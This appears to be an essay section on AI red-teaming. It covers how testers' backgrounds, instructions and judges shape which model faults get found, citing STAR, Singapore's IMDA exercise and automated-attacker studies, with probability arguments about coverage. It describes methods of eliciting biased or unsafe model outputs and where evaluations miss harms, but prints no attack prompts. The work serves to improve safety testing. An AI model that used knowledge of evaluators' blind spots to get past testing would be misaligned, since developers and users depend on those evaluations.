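The specialists' common training can still limit them. Suppose it prepares them for only 60% of such flaws, and each specialist has a one-in-three chance of finding any given flaw among those. Each specialist's overall chance of finding a flaw is still 20%, but the chance that at least one of five finds it is now only 52%, and adding more specialists can't raise that above 60%.

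*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gives some evidence of how much skill matters. Among contestants who reported expertise in neither AI nor security contests, 85% completed at most one challenge, while 91% of those who knew a lot about AI but little about such contests completed several. Knowing how to use AI may have made up for a lack of security training, although people who know AI well probably have other technical skills too.

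Specialists in the same profession can also find very different things. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten security professionals to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each found between 3 and 13 valid faults, and together they found 49 different ones. Only 20 of their 69 valid reports repeated a fault that someone else had already found. Most of the professionals found the same two faults, but most of the other faults were each found by only one or two people. An eleventh tester would probably have found more. The small overlap doesn't prove that the professionals thought differently, because such a large network gave them many places to look.

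### What testers look for

A large red team can be less varied than its size suggests if a few members produce most of the attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early test at Anthropic in which about 50 of 324 American crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. If a community made up 2% of such a workforce, the team would include six or seven people from that community, but there would be a 36% chance that none of them was among the 50. Only 115 workers answered a survey about their background, and because the data were anonymous, the researchers couldn't test whether background affected what people found.

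Google DeepMind's STAR project gave testers more specific tasks. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with an AI model. A program generated the instructions for each conversation, including which rule the tester should try to make the model break. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target.

The researchers then used software to sort conversations from STAR and other sources into 20 topics, four of which are shown in the table. DEF CON is a hacker convention that held a public red-teaming contest in 2023. The last column covers conversations in which ordinary users flagged a model's behaviour.

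| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, mainly about women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | 12% | under 1% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |

Each team concentrated on different topics, and the two with more open-ended instructions didn't cover a wider range than STAR. None paid much attention to ordinary advice, the subject of nearly a third of the flagged conversations. Users may flag a reply because it is useless, so a red team needn't copy their priorities, but a developer could use such a comparison to find neglected topics.

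STAR also tested whether people are better at finding faults that concern their own group. In half the conversations about a particular group, the tester belonged to it. These testers made the model break the assigned rule 26% of the time, compared with 29% for outsiders, a difference that chance could easily explain. One possible reason members did no better is that the instructions had already told outsiders which group to ask about. Members and outsiders may also have found different faults, despite their similar success rates.

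Shared instructions can narrow even a varied team's search. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 on manual testing and 190 on automated testing. Some instructions asked testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single area such as medicine. In simulations with AI attackers, changing only the instructions changed the success rate. The paper didn't measure how far instructions narrow a human team's search, but testers told to look for medical errors are unlikely to report a racist joke.

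### Local knowledge in the Singapore exercise

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 testers from nine Asian countries, all experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes workshops, held before testing began, in which each country's experts chose the kinds of bias that most concerned them. India's experts chose caste, which isn't among the nine categories of the American benchmark that the organisers used to start the discussion. Vietnam's experts raised bias against younger people, whereas Western discussions of age bias usually concern older people.

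The experts then tested four models in English and in their own languages. In one Thai conversation, a model endorsed a false and insulting meaning of an idiom that people normally use for someone clever or experienced. A tester who didn't know the idiom would have had no reason to object. The organisers encouraged coverage by giving bonus points for finding several kinds of bias and for unusual examples.

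The exercise had no comparison team of outsiders, so it can't show how many of these faults other testers would have missed. It also averaged six experts per country, too few to represent a whole society. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next exercise, in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries instead tested whether AI applications leak data. Technical skill may matter more than cultural knowledge for that task.

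Looking for insults to one's own group can be distressing. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. In sessions of about 45 minutes, they made 82 attempts to elicit this prejudice from AI models, and 52 succeeded. On average, the participants' distress rose sharply and their view of their own group worsened, although their personal self-esteem didn't clearly change. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because of their reactions, despite having screened applicants for signs of trauma. This study had no outsiders for comparison either, so it provides better evidence of the harm of such recruitment than of the benefit.

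### Choosing testers and describing them

Developers can also let anyone take part and then keep the best performers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 pilot open to every adult US resident. It enrolled 457 people, and the organisers picked the team for a second exercise from the 30 highest scorers. A community that made up 2% of the entrants and scored like everyone else would have a 54% chance of having no members in the top 30. Kennedy and colleagues describe the resulting team as broad but give no breakdown.

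Choosing testers by their individual scores can also produce a team whose members find the same faults, as in Hong and Page's theorem about groups of the best problem solvers. Suppose two applicants find the same ten faults and a third finds four others. A team of the two highest scorers would find ten faults, while a team of the third applicant and either of the others would find fourteen. After choosing the first tester, a developer could credit the remaining applicants only for faults the team hasn't already found.

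Developers differ in what they publish about their testers. For a test of one of its safeguards, Anthropic invited 405 people and asked applicants how experienced they were at attacking language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that most of the people Anthropic recruited had some experience. Readers can use this to judge the team's technical skill, but not to learn which languages or communities the testers know. Weidinger and colleagues published the ethnicity, gender, age, religion and disabilities of STAR's participants, all of whom lived in the United States. They note that very few red-teaming reports include such information about the people who judge the results.

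Other evidence suggests that many teams have similar training. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research finding that most employees who do this work have limited knowledge of areas such as language, culture, law and ethics. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that none of its 22 interviewees had done red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

### Deciding whether a reported fault is real

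Once a tester reports something, someone has to decide whether it is a fault. For technical weaknesses, another person can often repeat the steps and check the result. Only 2 of the 71 reports from the professionals in Lin and colleagues' study were invalid. Whether a reply counts as offensive or misleading usually depends on the judges' opinions or knowledge, and if the judges vote, the majority can reject what a minority discovered.

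Five specially recruited testers find the fault 83% of the time. Suppose judges with the same background as these testers recognise it as a fault 80% of the time, and other judges 10% of the time. If three judges drawn at random from the population vote independently and the majority decides, they accept the testers' report only 8% of the time, so the fault is both found and accepted about 6% of the time. With three judges who have the relevant background, this rises to about 75%.

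STAR found a real but much smaller difference of this kind. Judges who belonged to the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations. The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%, which fits the separate results for hate speech and stereotypes better. For hate speech the rates were 50% and about 40%, while for stereotypes the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. As with other ratings of harm, the higher rate doesn't prove that group members were more accurate. Group members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, which outsiders may have missed or considered harmless.

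Two judges rated each STAR conversation on a four-point scale and explained their decisions. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third judge, called an arbitrator, read both explanations and gave a separate rating. Arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of taking a side. The researchers kept all three ratings. Agreement among judges was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale like Cohen's kappa. Some disputes arose because the rules were unclear, for example about whether a fictional story that contains a stereotype promotes it.

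Arbitration only helps when judges disagree, so a case never reaches an arbitrator if both judges misread the rule in the same way. In STAR, when a rule concerned a targeted group, the arbitrator also came from that group. A developer could send a few unanimous cases to an arbitrator with a different background to find out how often judges share a misreading.

Differences between judges can also look like differences between models. In the Singapore exercise, judges accepted 49% of the 829 English reports and 67% of the 1,380 reports in regional languages. IMDA suggests that the models' safeguards may be weaker in regional languages, but warns of other possible explanations. One is that staff affiliated with IMDA judged the English reports, while judges proficient in each regional language judged the rest. The percentages also cover only replies that testers chose to report, so they don't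 measure how often the models showed bias.

Judges need local knowledge to reject testers' reports as well as to accept them. One tester objected when a model suggested cities in the Indian state of Bihar to a man from Bihar who was looking for a partner. IMDA points out that many people in India look for a partner from their own region, so the reply may have been reasonable.

*What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when a single researcher labelled AI replies. A programmer can tell whether a piece of code would work but may believe an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country, and three programmers might all believe it.

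Many developers use automated judges instead. Wan and colleagues gave eight of them the same 1,040 replies, and all eight agreed on 89%. But the researcher had labelled only 48 replies as harmful, and the judges disagreed on 39 of those. When faults are rare, judges can agree on nearly all replies and still disagree on most of the faulty ones. One judge missed 35 of the 48, including 23 replies to requests for misinformation, for which it had no category.

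### What it means to find nothing

A team's make-up also affects how reassuring a clean result is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the fault visible to 10% of the population, and the testers find nothing. The chance stays at 50% if the testers were twenty people without the relevant background, falls to 35% if they were twenty people chosen at random, and falls to 14% if they were the five recruited for their background.

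Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a more general formula. Let $q_1$ be the probability that one trial exposes harm in an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so in an acceptable one. After $n$ independent trials without a harmful result, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

If the probabilities are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 520 clean trials reduce a 50% suspicion to about 7%. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, 520 clean trials reduce it only to about 44%. For a team that can't recognise the harm, both probabilities are zero and further trials provide no evidence.

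Kaur concludes that improving detection is more efficient than adding trials. Suppose a test exposes 90% of unsafe models and raises a false alarm for 10% of acceptable ones. A single clean result then gives about as much evidence that a model is acceptable as 4,400 clean trials would if unsafe models failed 1 trial in 1,000 and acceptable ones failed 1 in 2,000. One way to improve detection is to recruit someone who can recognise a neglected kind of harm.

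### What automated testers leave for people

Automated testers are most useful for faults that are rare but easy to recognise. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a fault, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly find it, and few human teams could make that many. However, Gaikwad (2026) points out in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that comparisons favouring automated testers usually measure how thoroughly they search a list of harms developers chose in advance. More attempts won't reveal a harm that isn't on the list. Gaikwad examined a current model's replies to non-English prompts and found harms that English tests had missed. Gaikwad argues that developers need evaluators who know settings different from their own.

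Automated attackers can also become repetitive. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites evidence that AI models' outputs become less varied when developers train them on feedback or on their own narrowed outputs. It recommends tracking the variety of attacks as well as their success rate. Some developers reward attackers for producing novel attacks. Running many copies of the same attacker is a poor substitute, for the same reason that AI raters that make the same mistakes add little to one another.

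Lin and colleagues' best AI agent ranked above nine of the ten professionals on a score that combined the difficulty and seriousness of the faults found. But it found only nine valid faults, while the professionals together found 49. The agent used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may find far more, but a high individual score wouldn't show that an agent could replace a whole team.

People also decide what automated testers look for. Feffer and colleagues note that a person still writes the instructions, and those instructions limit which harms an automated test can find. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) considers manual testing critical for finding new kinds of weakness, even as automation becomes more common. IMDA plans to use the reports from Singapore to build automated tests of cultural bias. Developers could run these tests cheaply on each new model and spend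 the money saved on testers from places and professions that earlier teams left out.
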